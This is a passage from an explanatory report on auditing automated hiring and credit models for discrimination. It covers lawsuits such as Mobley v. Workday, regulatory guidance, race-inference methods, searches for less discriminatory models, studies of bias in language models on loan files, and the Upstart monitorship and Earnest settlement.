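The studies tested models on different tasks, so their results don't directly contradict one another. Scoring one CV, choosing between two and matching text can reveal different biases in the same model, and a few extra sentences in the prompt can change the result. An auditor therefore has to use the employer's own prompt, model version and cutoff. Most of the models in these studies are also several generations old.

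These tests show how a name changes a model's answer when everything else stays the same, but not how many employers use such a model or whether recruiters follow it. They also miss gaps unrelated to names. A model that penalises career breaks would treat "Emily" and "Greg" identically on matched CVs and still reject more women, because more women take such breaks. pymetrics' models didn't take names as input, so such a test would have found nothing wrong with them.

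### The British regulator's audits

A data protection regulator can examine parts of a hiring tool that neither outcome data nor name tests reveal. Between August 2023 and May 2024, Britain's Information Commissioner's Office audited companies that sell AI for finding, screening and selecting job candidates. The companies took part voluntarily. The office published a summary in November 2024 without identifying which company had which fault.

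Some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics. Others inferred candidates' sex and ethnicity from their names, often without the candidates' knowledge. Some vendors used these inferences to check for bias, but the regulator said they were not accurate enough for this. Some tools collected far more personal data than they needed and kept it indefinitely in databases of potential candidates, who didn't know they were included.

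The regulator made almost 300 recommendations, and the companies accepted or partly accepted all of them. The recommendations included collecting less data, telling candidates how the tool uses their information, and specifying in the contract whether the vendor or the employer is responsible for that information. The audits tested compliance with data protection law and did not produce selection rates for each tool, so a vendor could follow every recommendation and still sell a model with a large gap in selection rates between groups.

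### What the Workday case could reveal

During the discovery stage of a lawsuit, applicants can demand records that a vendor would not volunteer. Discovery in *Mobley v. Workday* has already taken a long time.

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's software and was rejected every time. Some applicants say they were rejected within hours, which they take as a sign that no person had read their applications. They also allege that Workday trains its AI on data about employers' existing staff and so reproduces past bias (Dayton's BIN 1340, *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, 2026). Workday denies this and says its tools assess qualifications.

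The judge, Rita Lin, threw out the claim that Workday discriminated on purpose but allowed claims of disparate impact. In May 2025, she provisionally let people aged 40 and over join a collective age-discrimination claim. Mobley had met the "low bar" for this step, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). More than 15,000 people have since joined. In July 2026, the judge refused Workday an early appeal of her ruling that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age law, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

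In September, the applicants asked to bring further claims on behalf of everyone affected, which Workday says could be millions of people. Workday opposed this in November and asked the judge to break up the group bringing the age claims. She will hear both requests on March 9, 2027. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminates.

The November filings show how hard it is to audit a product through a lawsuit. According to Bot Mutiny, Workday argues there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the 15,000 people. One of the disputed features compares an applicant's skills with the job posting and gives the employer a label such as "strong" or "low", but each employer chooses whether to turn it on. Workday also says the data from discovery don't include age, so the applicants' expert did not compare results by age, which is the most basic calculation in an audit for age discrimination.

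In its best-sounding argument, Workday notes that the applicants report the same result, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. But the applicants joined the case because employers kept turning them down, so similar reports from both groups would be unsurprising. A useful test would cover everyone who applied, including those who got interviews, and measure whether older applicants fell further behind younger ones at employers that had the feature on, after allowing for differences between the jobs.

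Workday's records might make this possible if they show which features each employer had turned on, what label each applicant received and what the employer did next, but getting them is slow. In January 2026, the applicants told the court that Workday's production of documents had been late or incomplete and that they had postponed "virtually all depositions", according to a court order in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2026).

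### The Eightfold case asks for the file instead

Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik are suing Eightfold AI. They argue that its score is a kind of consumer report, like a credit report, and that the Fair Credit Reporting Act therefore applies. This claim doesn't require them to prove a gap between groups. Under the Act, an employer that uses such a report must tell applicants, get their permission, and give them a copy before rejecting them because of it. The company that compiles the report must take reasonable steps to make it accurate, and must investigate if the applicant disputes it.

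The main legal question is whether scoring applicants for employers makes Eightfold a consumer reporting agency under the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970. The answer may depend partly on where the data come from, which the two sides dispute. Discovery could settle that dispute and also show what goes into the 0-to-5 score and how often employers open low-scoring applications.

If Kistler and Bhaumik win, applicants could find and correct errors that a statistical audit would not detect, such as a degree missing from their record. But neither their win nor Colorado's new law would reveal a gap between groups, which is the issue in the Workday case.

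### How California treats testing for bias

Rules from California's Civil Rights Council, in effect since October 2025, make an employer's testing of automated hiring systems part of the evidence in discrimination cases. They apply the state's existing discrimination law to these systems and require employers to keep related records for four years. A vendor that screens applicants for an employer can count as the employer's agent, which matters to companies like Workday. In June 2026, the judge in *Mobley* refused to dismiss the claims under California law, Law360 reports.

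The rules don't require an audit, but a court may consider whether the employer tested for bias, how good, recent and broad the testing was, what the results were and what the employer did about them. An applicant can therefore cite an employer's failure to test, or its decision to carry on after finding a ratio of 0.6.

This is a better incentive than simply requiring an audit, because a weak audit earns less credit. An employer that relied on a vendor's pooled figures from several years ago would struggle to show that its testing was recent or covered the job in question. But the quality of the testing matters only if someone sues, and most rejected applicants never learn enough to do so.

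Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* that since October 2026 Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims, so they can't answer a claim by blaming the software.

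## Lending: testing a credit model for accuracy and discrimination

Lenders test their models for discrimination more routinely than employers do, mainly because government examiners ask to see the results. For *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), Black, Bogen and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, vendors and regulators in the US financial industry. Every interviewee at a lender covered by fair-lending law described a unit responsible for preventing discrimination. One lawyer's team searched for fairer models more to avoid "an unpleasant fair lending exam" than out of fear of lawsuits. The interviews took place before the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed disparate impact from its credit rules in April 2026, so some lenders may since have cut back on testing.

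Suppose a bank has built a model that estimates each personal loan applicant's chance of default from 40 inputs. The bank will refuse anyone whose estimate is above 15%. Before the bank uses the model, one team checks whether the estimates are accurate and another checks whether the model disadvantages a protected group.

### Validation by staff who did not build the model

In April 2011, US bank supervisors issued guidance on how to check models, known as SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve warned banks that they could lose money on decisions based on incorrect or misused models. On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other banking agencies replaced SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps the earlier guidance's three parts of validation, which cover the model's design, its results and its performance after launch.

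The validators first check whether the model's design makes sense. For example, if the bank trained the model on people who applied in branches, it may not work for people who apply by phone. They might also build a simpler model to see whether the complicated one predicts any better.

They then compare the model's predictions with what borrowers did, which is called back-testing. The bank's results might look like this:

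| Predicted risk | Borrowers | Expected defaults | Actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5% (average 3%) | 4,000 | 120 | 116 |
| 5–10% (average 7%) | 2,000 | 140 | 151 |
| 10–15% (average 12%) | 1,000 | 120 | 170 |

In the riskiest band, 17% of borrowers defaulted instead of the predicted 12%, a difference too large to be chance. The bank is lending to people whose true risk is above its limit, so the validators would tell the developers to correct the estimates. The 11 extra defaults in the middle band could easily be chance. The table leaves out everyone the bank refused, so it can't show whether the model was right about them.

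Validators also measure how well the model ranks people, often with a figure called the AUC (area under the curve). The AUC is the probability that the model gave a randomly chosen borrower who defaulted a higher risk than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. A coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. The bank's model scores 0.780. The AUC would not reveal the fault in the riskiest band, because it depends only on the order of the risk estimates and would stay the same if every estimate were doubled.

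The bank keeps monitoring the model after launch because a recession or a new type of customer can make old patterns unreliable. A bank that buys its model should still validate it, even if the vendor withholds the code.

The agencies want "effective challenge" from reviewers with the expertise to find faults, the independence to report them and the influence to get them fixed. Management Solutions' *Revised Guide on Model Risk Management*, a consultancy's comparison of the old and new guidance, describes the new guidance as more flexible about where these reviewers are placed in the organisation.

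The 2026 guidance covers conventional statistical models and most machine learning, including the invented bank's model. It excludes generative AI and AI agents, which the agencies call "novel and rapidly evolving". The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they won't criticise a bank just for not following it. They can still act if poor management of a model leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

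The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, withdrew its 1997 guidance for examining credit-scoring models. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the agencies also plan to ask for information on how banks use AI.

The new guidance defines model risk in terms of financial consequences. A model that predicts defaults well can pass validation even if it leads the bank to reject far more people from one group, so the bank needs a separate test for discrimination.

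### Reviewing the inputs for proxies

Fair-lending staff usually start by checking the model's inputs. According to Black and colleagues, they look for protected traits, then ask whether each remaining input has an intuitive connection with creditworthiness and whether it correlates strongly with a protected trait. A former regulator told the researchers that lenders often keep red, yellow and green lists of inputs. A bank might put postcodes on the red list (banned), length of time at an address on the yellow list (to be investigated) and missed payments on the green list (allowed).

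Many useful credit factors correlate with race, so a correlation alone doesn't settle whether a model discriminates. *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (2025) gives the example of a lender whose model relies heavily on postcodes, when a model based on credit scores would be less discriminatory. The lender might argue that its model saves the cost of buying credit reports. If the two models cost about the same, the case for using credit scores is stronger.

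Checking inputs one at a time can also miss proxies that work in combination. An applicant's employer, type of phone and usual shops might each predict race poorly but together predict it well, so lenders also test the model as a whole.

### Comparing approvals and prices

Suppose the bank's model would approve 70% of white applicants and 50.4% of Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.72. Lenders also divide the gap between the groups' average scores by the typical spread of scores. Black and colleagues found no agreed standard for how large a gap should prompt further work.

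*Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) cites federal figures for a common type of home loan in 2023, when lenders refused 16.6% of Black applicants and 5.8% of non-Hispanic white applicants. The impact ratio, which is the share of Black applicants not refused divided by the same share for white applicants, is 0.89. This passes the four-fifths rule because lenders refused few people overall.

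The bank's gap may partly reflect differences in debt or payment history. To find out, analysts compare applicants with similar credit factors. If the bank approves 66% of white and 62% of Black applicants with similar files, four percentage points remain unexplained. But analysts can get the wrong answer if they leave out something the lender considered, or adjust for an input that is a proxy for race. With a fully automated model, adjusting for every input always makes the gap disappear, because the model gives identical files identical scores.

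In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by comparing profits across groups. If a lender sets interest rates to match risk, loans to different groups should earn similar returns. A group whose loans earn more is probably paying too much for its level of risk.

In a study of 79,251 personal loans that a US online lending platform made in 2019, loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7% a year, compared with 8.3% to 8.8% for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. Loans to women returned 9.1% and loans to men 8.3%. The lower returns on loans to Black borrowers and men mean they got relatively cheap loans for their level of risk.

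The platform withheld its own risk scores, so the researchers rebuilt the model from the same inputs. Their version underestimated Black borrowers' risk and overestimated women's. Neither the lender's profit targets nor differences in how people shopped for loans explained the gaps.

Default rates alone would have been a poor test of discrimination. If a lender refuses everyone whose risk of default is above 10%, most borrowers in one group might have a risk of 2% while most in another have a risk of 8%. The second group would default more often even though the lender held both to the same standard.

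Adding race and sex to the rebuilt model corrected its estimates but barely changed the AUC, which went from 0.665 to 0.667. The change would also have reduced Black applicants' approval rate by 3 percentage points and raised women's by 1.5. US law prohibits lenders from using race or sex this way. An auditor comparing approval rates would call the change harmful to Black applicants, while one checking the accuracy of the risk estimates would call it a correction.

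The profit test covers only people who received loans, so a lender would pass if it turned away creditworthy Black applicants at random but charged those it approved fairly.

### Inferring race from a name and an address

US mortgage lenders ask applicants for their race and report the answers to the government. Other lenders rarely have this information because credit rules generally stop them from asking, except to test their own compliance. Black and colleagues found that lenders seldom use this exception, partly because they can estimate race instead.

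The usual method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). It starts with the racial mix of people who have a given surname, then updates it according to where the applicant lives:

P(race | surname, area) = P(race | surname) × P(area | race) ÷ the sum of the same product for every race

Here P(area | race) is the share of all Americans of that race who live in the applicant's small census area. Suppose 60% of people with the applicant's surname are white, 30% are Black and 10% belong to other groups.

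| Group | Share of surname | Residents per million of the group nationally | Product | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.60 | 2 | 1.2 | 11% |
| Black | 0.30 | 30 | 9.0 | 84% |
| Other | 0.10 | 5 | 0.5 | 5% |

The products add up to 10.7, so the probability that the applicant is Black is 9.0 ÷ 10.7, or 84%. If the applicant instead lived in an area with 10 of every million white Americans, 1 of every million Black Americans and 5 of every million others, that probability would be 4%.

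The formula assumes that, within each racial group, people's surnames are unrelated to where they live. The method often misclassifies Black people in mostly white areas as white, and it can also misclassify people who changed their surname when they married.

These mistakes can hide discrimination. Suppose a lender approves 80% of white applicants and 60% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.75. If a quarter of the people labelled Black are white, and 5% of those labelled white are Black, the measured rates are 79% for white applicants and 65% for Black applicants. The ratio becomes 0.82, which passes the four-fifths rule.

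Coots and colleagues cite research finding that inferred race can lead analysts to greatly underestimate disparities. Using inferred race can also exaggerate disparities, because the method assigns Black applicants the highest probability of being Black when they live in mostly Black areas, and these applicants may have lower incomes than Black applicants elsewhere.

Analysts can assign each person to the most likely group or count the applicant above as 84% Black and 11% white. Coots and colleagues tried both and reached similar conclusions, but both methods could share the same error. BISG gives no information about disability. Lenders can estimate sex from first names, but have no established method for most other protected traits.

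### Searching for a less discriminatory alternative

When a model shows a large gap, many lenders look for another model that predicts defaults about as well but has a smaller gap. Most of the lenders that Black and colleagues heard about removed one input at a time, retrained the model and checked the result. One engineer called this "an old school method" that no longer works, since a complex model can often reconstruct a missing input from the others. A few lenders instead trained thousands of models with different inputs and settings.

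Model developers often can't see applicants' race or even the results of the discrimination test. Lenders fear that using race during development could count as intentional discrimination. One engineer said developers were told to change a model without learning what was wrong with it. One bank gives its developers a tool that estimates bias but limits how often they can use it, so they can't work out applicants' race by trial and error.

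The invented bank's search might produce these candidates:

| Model | What the developers changed | AUC | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Nothing (the original model) | 0.780 | 0.72 |
| B | Removed time at current address | 0.779 | 0.74 |
| C | Changed several inputs and settings | 0.775 | 0.81 |
| D | Removed all past borrowing | 0.751 | 0.79 |
| E | Kept only income and debts | 0.735 | 0.86 |

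The team can plot each model as a dot, with accuracy on the vertical axis and the impact ratio on the horizontal. Model D is a poor choice because C is better on both measures. A line through the other four, called the Pareto frontier, shows the best accuracy the team found at each ratio. The line is almost flat from A to C and then drops steeply. Moving from C to E lowers accuracy eight times as much as moving from A to C, and improves the ratio less.

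If model C still approves 70% of white applicants, it approves 56.7% of Black applicants instead of 50.4%. Among 2,000 Black applicants, 126 more would get a loan.

Someone suing a company usually can't draw this plot because they lack the company's model and data. In *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints*, Cen, Karthik and colleagues (2025) propose estimating the frontier from as few as seven small models and a sample of the company's data. So far they have tested the method only on artificial data.

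### How much accuracy a lender should give up

The bank must now decide whether an AUC of 0.775 is good enough. The lender Upstart and its outside monitor reached an impasse over this kind of question. The law sets no numerical threshold. *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025) finds that courts and regulators have described an acceptable alternative as "equally effective", "approximately equally effective" or one that serves "the same purpose". The bank could reject model C under the first wording, but less easily under the other two.

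Lenders also differ in how much accuracy they are willing to lose. Black and colleagues heard about some that accept a loss of 1% to 2%, which would allow model C, whose AUC is 0.6% lower, and others that accept none. One participant said modellers would argue that a change of 0.000001 in the AUC was meaningful.

The bank has reasons to resist using model C. If the model raised losses from 4.0% to 4.1% on $1 billion of loans, the bank would lose another $1 million. Some of the extra borrowers would default and damage their credit records. A lawyer at one lender said regulators don't expect the company to make decisions that lose money.

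But a lower AUC doesn't necessarily lead to worse lending decisions. Model C might misrank applicants with 1% and 2% risks, all of whom the bank would approve anyway. The difference may also be partly noise. Even with 79,251 loans, Coots and colleagues' AUC estimate of 0.665 had a margin of error of about ±0.004, though comparing two models on the same loans is more precise.

Some participants also saw a double standard, because lenders let a model's performance decline by 2.5% or even 5% before retraining it. This is a strong argument against a tolerance of zero, since a lender that accepts such a decline for its own convenience can hardly object to a 0.6% loss that would reduce a racial gap. The bank would do better to estimate how much money it would lose at its actual cutoff than to argue about the AUC.

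### Why a better model may disappoint

A search can find a model that looks fairer only by luck. Suppose the bank trains 100 models that all have a true impact ratio of 0.72, but measures each with a typical error of 0.03. If the errors are independent, the highest measured ratio will be about 0.80. The bank would choose that model, but its impact ratio among new applicants would still be about 0.72.

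*What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) shows that results on existing data can never be enough to identify a less discriminatory model. If there is no limit on complexity, a rule can be perfectly accurate on one set of past applicants and have no gap between groups on another by memorising the right answers, yet be useless for anyone else.

They also tested a simple search. They retrained each type of model on random samples of the data, or with different random starting values, and chose the version with the smallest gap in selection rates from up to 100 versions. They then measured that version's gap on data they had not used in the search.

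When models predicted income from census records, the gap shrank by 0.6 to 4.5 percentage points, depending on the method. Random forests, which combine many decision trees, also became slightly more accurate, while a simpler model became less accurate. On a small German credit dataset, where the original gap was tiny, no reduction was statistically significant. The search picked the model with the smallest gap on new data only about 1% of the time, no better than choosing one of the 100 models at random.

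A lender can search honestly for a fair model and still reject one that later turns out to be fairer. Laufer and colleagues argue against punishing lenders for this. To guard against results that are due to chance, the lender should choose a model using data from one set of applicants and report its ratio for another.

More recent research suggests that alternatives are common, at least in public data. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) found that the gap between groups varied widely among models trained on the same data, while their accuracy differed by less than 5% in almost every test. The main exception was random forests trained on US mortgage records, where choosing the model with the smallest gap could reduce accuracy by about 5%. The researchers warn that their results may not apply to commercial models, because lenders have far more data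 and more informative inputs.

### Telling a refused borrower why

Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders to give refused borrowers specific reasons, including the main ones. A lender can't just say that the borrower did not meet its internal standards. Lenders report mortgage refusals using nine codes, such as debt-to-income ratio, credit history, collateral and "other".

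A complex model doesn't produce reasons by itself, so lenders can use a method such as SHAP to estimate how much each input contributed. Suppose the average applicant has a 10% risk and the model gives a refused applicant 24%, because of high debts and a missed payment. High debts alone would raise the estimate to 14%, and the missed payment alone would raise it to 16%.

- Debts add 4 points if SHAP counts them first (10% to 14%) and 8 if it counts them second (16% to 24%), an average of 6.
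- The missed payment adds 6 points if counted first and 10 if counted second, an average of 8.

Together they account for the full 14 points, and the bank would list the missed payment first. But the borrower can't tell from these figures what would change the decision. Subtracting the missed payment's 8 points from 24% leaves 16%, above the bank's limit of 15%. Without the missed payment, however, the model would estimate 14% and the bank would approve the loan.

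SHAP figures also depend on whom the bank compares the applicant with. An input can look unimportant when the comparison is with the average applicant but decisive when it is with someone who narrowly got a loan. When two inputs are closely related, the method may split the effect between them so that neither looks like a main reason. SHAP can give a reasonable account of how a model reached a score, but it can't prove that the score was fair or the data correct.

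Language models can write more natural-sounding reasons, but these may not describe how the model decided. In *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, AlMarri (2025) asked language models to predict defaults on real loans and explain their predictions. The explanations often didn't match the inputs that SHAP identified as important.

### Language models that judge loan files

In November 2026, Agarwal and colleagues published the most detailed recent test of language models on loan decisions. They took mortgage applications that lenders had refused in 2023, all from areas of five US states with large Black, Hispanic or Asian populations. They gave each model two versions of every application. One had the original neighbourhood's income level and percentage of minority residents, and the other had the figures for a mostly white neighbourhood with a similar income level in the same metropolitan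 area. The applicant's finances were the same in both versions.

The researchers used 8,373 such pairs and four small models whose weights anyone can download. They also tried adding instructions meant to prevent bias. In the table, a gap of 12 means the model refused the minority-neighbourhood version 12 percentage points more often, averaged over 15 combinations of state and racial group.

| Model | Combinations with a significant gap | Gap with no added instruction | Gap when told to ignore the neighbourhood | Gap when told to act as a fair-lending examiner |
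|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15 of 15 | 12.0 | 5.6 | 14.1 |
| Llama-Open-Finance 8B | 13 of 15 | 8.8 | 8.2 | 9.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 11 of 15 | 4.1 | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 2 of 15 | 0.6 | near 0 | 1.8 |

The largest gap was for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, where Llama 3.1 refused 54.7% of applications with the original neighbourhood and 34.0% with the white one. The impact ratio, calculated from approval rates, was 0.69. No instruction reduced the gap in all four models.

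Mistral would have passed a test of refusal rates alone, but the reasons it gave differed between the two versions. Among New York applications that it refused in both versions, it cited "other", which an applicant can't correct or dispute, for 51.3% with the Hispanic neighbourhood and 7.7% with the white one. The finance model cited credit history more often for minority neighbourhoods in seven of the 15 combinations, although the files contained no credit history.

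The test probably exaggerates what a careful lender would see. The researchers gave the models the percentage of minority residents, which any review of inputs should have excluded, and left out credit scores, so the models had less financial information to rely on. They also did not use the models' standard prompt format, and larger commercial models may behave differently.

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, on 2,500 artificial loan files. Changing details such as an applicant's name or religion shifted approval rates by 1.5 to 6 percentage points, usually in favour of women and minority applicants. The models' explanations rarely gave these details as a reason, so a reviewer who read only the explanations would have missed the effect.

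In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026), a Gemma model approved mortgages equally for applicants with typically Black and white names. Results depend on the prompt, as in the hiring tests. In *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025), a model playing a Black loan officer charged Black applicants 0.92 percentage points more than white applicants with one prompt, but charged white applicants 1.74 points more with a longer one.

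Language models can also treat applicants differently before anyone makes a lending decision. *MortarBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that process mortgage applications, added deposits from named people and companies to bank statements and asked the models which deposits could be of foreign origin. Gemini, DeepSeek, Kimi and Claude flagged Arabic, Hindi and Mandarin Chinese names in all 120 cases. Together, the seven models tested flagged English names 15.7% of the time. If a lender asked for extra paperwork on every flagged deposit, some applicants would face more delays because of their relatives' names, and a comparison of approval rates might not reveal the difference.

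## Lending: who checks the lender

A bank's own staff run most of its fair-lending tests, and government examiners check their work. Lenders that aren't banks get less routine scrutiny, and campaign groups and state officials have sometimes checked them instead.

### How an examination differs from a commissioned audit

A bank examiner is a government official who can demand the bank's records, including its models, test results and loan files, while an auditor hired by the bank sees only what the contract allows. The bank can't choose the examiner, narrow the questions or end the work because it dislikes the findings. National banks fund their regulator, the OCC, through compulsory fees, so the examiner doesn't depend on the bank for future work.

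Examiners report to the bank's managers and board, and the law generally bars the bank from showing the report to outsiders. Mayer Brown's *Fair Lending Newsletter* (2020) describes allegations of redlining (avoiding minority neighbourhoods) that arose in this "non-public supervisory process". Secrecy makes sensitive material easier to examine. But a refused borrower can't find out whether examiners have faulted the model, and other lenders can't learn from any mistakes examiners found.

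Serious cases can become public. A banking agency must refer a case to the Justice Department if it has reason to believe that a lender has a pattern of illegally refusing or discouraging applicants. Agencies also publish some of their orders against lenders.

### Which lenders examiners reach

The OCC examines national banks, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) examine state-chartered banks, and the National Credit Union Administration examines federal credit unions. At banks and credit unions with more than $10 billion in assets, the CFPB checks compliance with most consumer-credit law. It can also examine nonbank mortgage, payday and private student lenders of any size. It doesn't normally examine an online company that makes only personal loans, unless it decides that the company poses a particular risk. The FTC can investigate and sue such a company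 but doesn't examine it regularly.

Many fintech firms supply the website and the model while a partner bank makes the loan. Regulators can examine these firms, and companies that sell credit scores to banks, as service providers to the banks. The CFPB can also examine the larger credit bureaus, which compile the records behind most scores. These powers don't guarantee an examination. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024) urged regulators to routinely review outside model developers' tests.

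In July 2025, the OCC told its examiners to stop looking for disparate impact. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* describes a wider effort by the Trump administration to curb fair-lending supervision and enforcement.

### How Upstart came to have a monitor

Upstart runs an online platform whose model helps partner banks approve and price personal loans. The model uses more than 1,500 inputs, including the applicant's education. In February 2020, the Student Borrower Protection Center, a campaign group, published quotes it had obtained from Upstart's website for an invented 24-year-old who wanted to borrow $30,000. The group varied the applicant's university and kept details such as income and savings the same. A graduate of Howard, a historically Black university, would have paid $3,499 more over the life of the loan than a graduate of New York University.

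Upstart replied that its model and the credit report behind the quotes had both changed during the roughly ten weeks of testing, and that these changes explained about half of the difference. The Center disputed this. The two sides couldn't easily settle the disagreement because an outsider testing a live system can't stop the model from changing.

Upstart then told a group of senators that it sorted universities by their new students' average admissions test scores. The Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil-rights group, objected that this put more than 95% of historically Black colleges in the bottom half. Upstart stopped using the test scores and grouped universities by their graduates' income instead. It also adjusted the figures so that universities where at least 80% of students belonged to one racial group would, on average, rank equally with the others.

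In December 2020, the three organisations appointed the law firm Relman Colfax as a neutral monitor to test the model and publish the findings, with help from a data firm and a statistician. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2021) records that Upstart agreed to adopt the monitor's recommendations for the length of the agreement.

Upstart had been giving the CFPB its own test results in confidence since 2017. In return for this and other commitments, the CFPB had said it had no present intention of acting against Upstart over its model. In 2019, the CFPB announced that the results showed no disparities that needed further analysis under the plan it had agreed with Upstart. The monitor later tested a different version of the model by its own standards and found a disparity. This doesn't prove the CFPB wrong, but outsiders couldn't judge the plan's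 standards because the plan was secret.

### What the monitor tested and found

The monitor first checked whether any input was a close proxy, meaning that it helped predict repayment mainly because it was correlated with a protected trait. It found no input likely to be a close proxy for race, national origin, sex or age. Some inputs could predict whether an applicant was 62 or older, but this wasn't the main reason they helped predict repayment. The monitor examined inputs one at a time, so it couldn't rule out proxies that the model created by combining them.

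The monitor then compared outcomes and investigated further if a group's impact ratio was below 0.90, a stricter limit than four-fifths, and the gap was statistically significant. The gap in approval rates for Black applicants met both conditions in data from 2021 and again in early 2022. Gaps in interest rates were too small to meet the threshold. The monitor left the exact ratios out of its public reports to protect Upstart's commercial secrets.

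Next, the monitor searched for a less discriminatory alternative by changing the model's inputs and settings. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022) focuses on two candidate models. Both would have approved more Black applicants, and Model 4 would have raised every tested group's ratio to at least 0.90. The error in the table measures how badly a model predicts default and early repayment, which both affect what a loan earns.

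| Change from Upstart's model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Average error | 4.8 points worse | 15.3 points worse |
| Applicants who accept a loan | 3.7% more | 10.5% more |
| Expected profit for banks and investors | 3.6% less | 12.2% less |

The monitor considered Model 2 acceptable and Model 4 too inaccurate. It would probably have recommended Model 2, but Upstart updated its model before the monitor finished the analysis. The monitor therefore recommended a method for judging future models, and Upstart rejected a crucial part of it.

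### Where the monitor and Upstart disagreed

A model's error varies with the loans used to test it. In this invented example, a lender tests its original model and a fairer one on the same five samples of loans:

| Sample | Original model's error | Fairer model's error | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 470 | 474 | 4 |
| 2 | 490 | 495 | 5 |
| 3 | 500 | 505 | 5 |
| 4 | 510 | 515 | 5 |
| 5 | 530 | 536 | 6 |
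| Average | 500 | 505 | 5 |

The monitor would ask how much the original model's average might vary. That average has a standard error of 10 points, so another five samples would average between 490 and 510 about 68% of the time. The fairer model's 505 falls within that range. The lender has already accepted this much variation by using the original model, so the monitor would presume that the fairer model meets the lender's business needs.

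Upstart would compare the two models sample by sample. The fairer model did worse on all five, so the loss, though small, is almost certainly real. Upstart would therefore keep the original model.

Upstart's method is better at showing whether two models differ, but it can't show whether a five-point difference matters. The monitor's range isn't a good measure of that either, because it shrinks as the lender tests more samples. The monitor calculated that testing 15 samples instead of five would lower the acceptable loss for Upstart's model from 10 points to about 5, although a five-point error would matter just as much as before.

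The monitor also tested performance on later loans. It trained a simplified version of Upstart's model and a fairer alternative on loans made before December 2018. The alternative was 8.9 points worse on other loans from that period but only 0.4 points worse on loans from early 2019, where it did better in two of five subsets. However, the monitor had used some later data to choose the alternative's inputs, which may have affected the result.

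Upstart's best evidence is the expected 3.6% fall in profit under Model 2. Upstart earns a fee on each loan, so it would gain directly from making more of them, but the banks and investors that fund the loans might take their money elsewhere. The estimate assumes that the original model's predictions are exactly right, so it is biased against any model that disagrees with them. It also can't include profits from reliable borrowers whom the original model refused. Model 2 predicted default alone as well as the original did, so its lower accuracy probably came mainly from predicting early repayment less well.

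The two sides still disagreed when the monitorship ended in March 2024. The monitor accepted that a court might side with Upstart. But it warned that a lender that requires a fairer model to be exactly as accurate as the original will rarely adopt one, because developers have already tuned the original for accuracy. The lender could then run elaborate tests for years without changing its model.

Upstart adopted most of the other recommendations. It now tests for disparate impact before every update and searches for alternatives when a ratio is below 0.90. Upstart believes its own approach can reduce disparities substantially, but Relman Colfax did not verify this.

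The monitorship gave the public far more detail about a working credit model than an examination normally would, but it was slow. The original plan was for seven more reports by October 2023, but the monitor published three, the last in 2024. The monitor noted that safeguards for Upstart's secrets had made testing much more laborious than a regulator's confidential tests.

### The Massachusetts settlement with Earnest

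A state attorney general can investigate a lender that no bank examiner visits. In July 2025, the student-loan company Earnest agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million to settle the state attorney general's allegations (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). Earnest denied breaking the law, and no court ruled on the allegations.

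The state's main allegation about the model was that it penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones by using the "cohort default rate", the average rate at which a university's former students default on their loans. Earnest used this rate to score people who wanted to refinance student loans until September 2017. The FDIC had already treated Sallie Mae's use of it as illegal discrimination in a public order in 2014.

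The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, the settlement itself, lists other alleged faults:

- Earnest never tested its models for disparate impact.
- Until 2018, staff could overrule the refinancing model without written rules for doing so, and Earnest designed a later model partly to copy the resulting decisions.
- Until June 2023, Earnest automatically refused applicants who were neither citizens nor green-card holders, without checking whether they could repay.
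- When the real reason for a refusal was missing from a drop-down menu, staff picked another one, so some applicants received false explanations.

Testing the model alone would have missed the last two, because the automatic refusals came from a separate rule and the false explanations came from the software staff used afterwards.

Earnest must now test its models and automatic refusal rules every year, and again after events such as an update or a credible complaint from an employee. It must keep a list of its models with their training data and test results, and record how it used each prediction. It can no longer use the cohort default rate or a university's rank. Earnest must report to the attorney general after an initial review and any corrections, and then every year for three more years. The attorney general can also demand the raw data on Massachusetts customers.

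Earnest can do all this testing itself, since hiring an outside reviewer is optional. The settlement sets no maximum gap between groups and doesn't require Earnest to publish its results. It lets the state check Earnest's work, much as an examiner would, but leaves the public almost as poorly informed.

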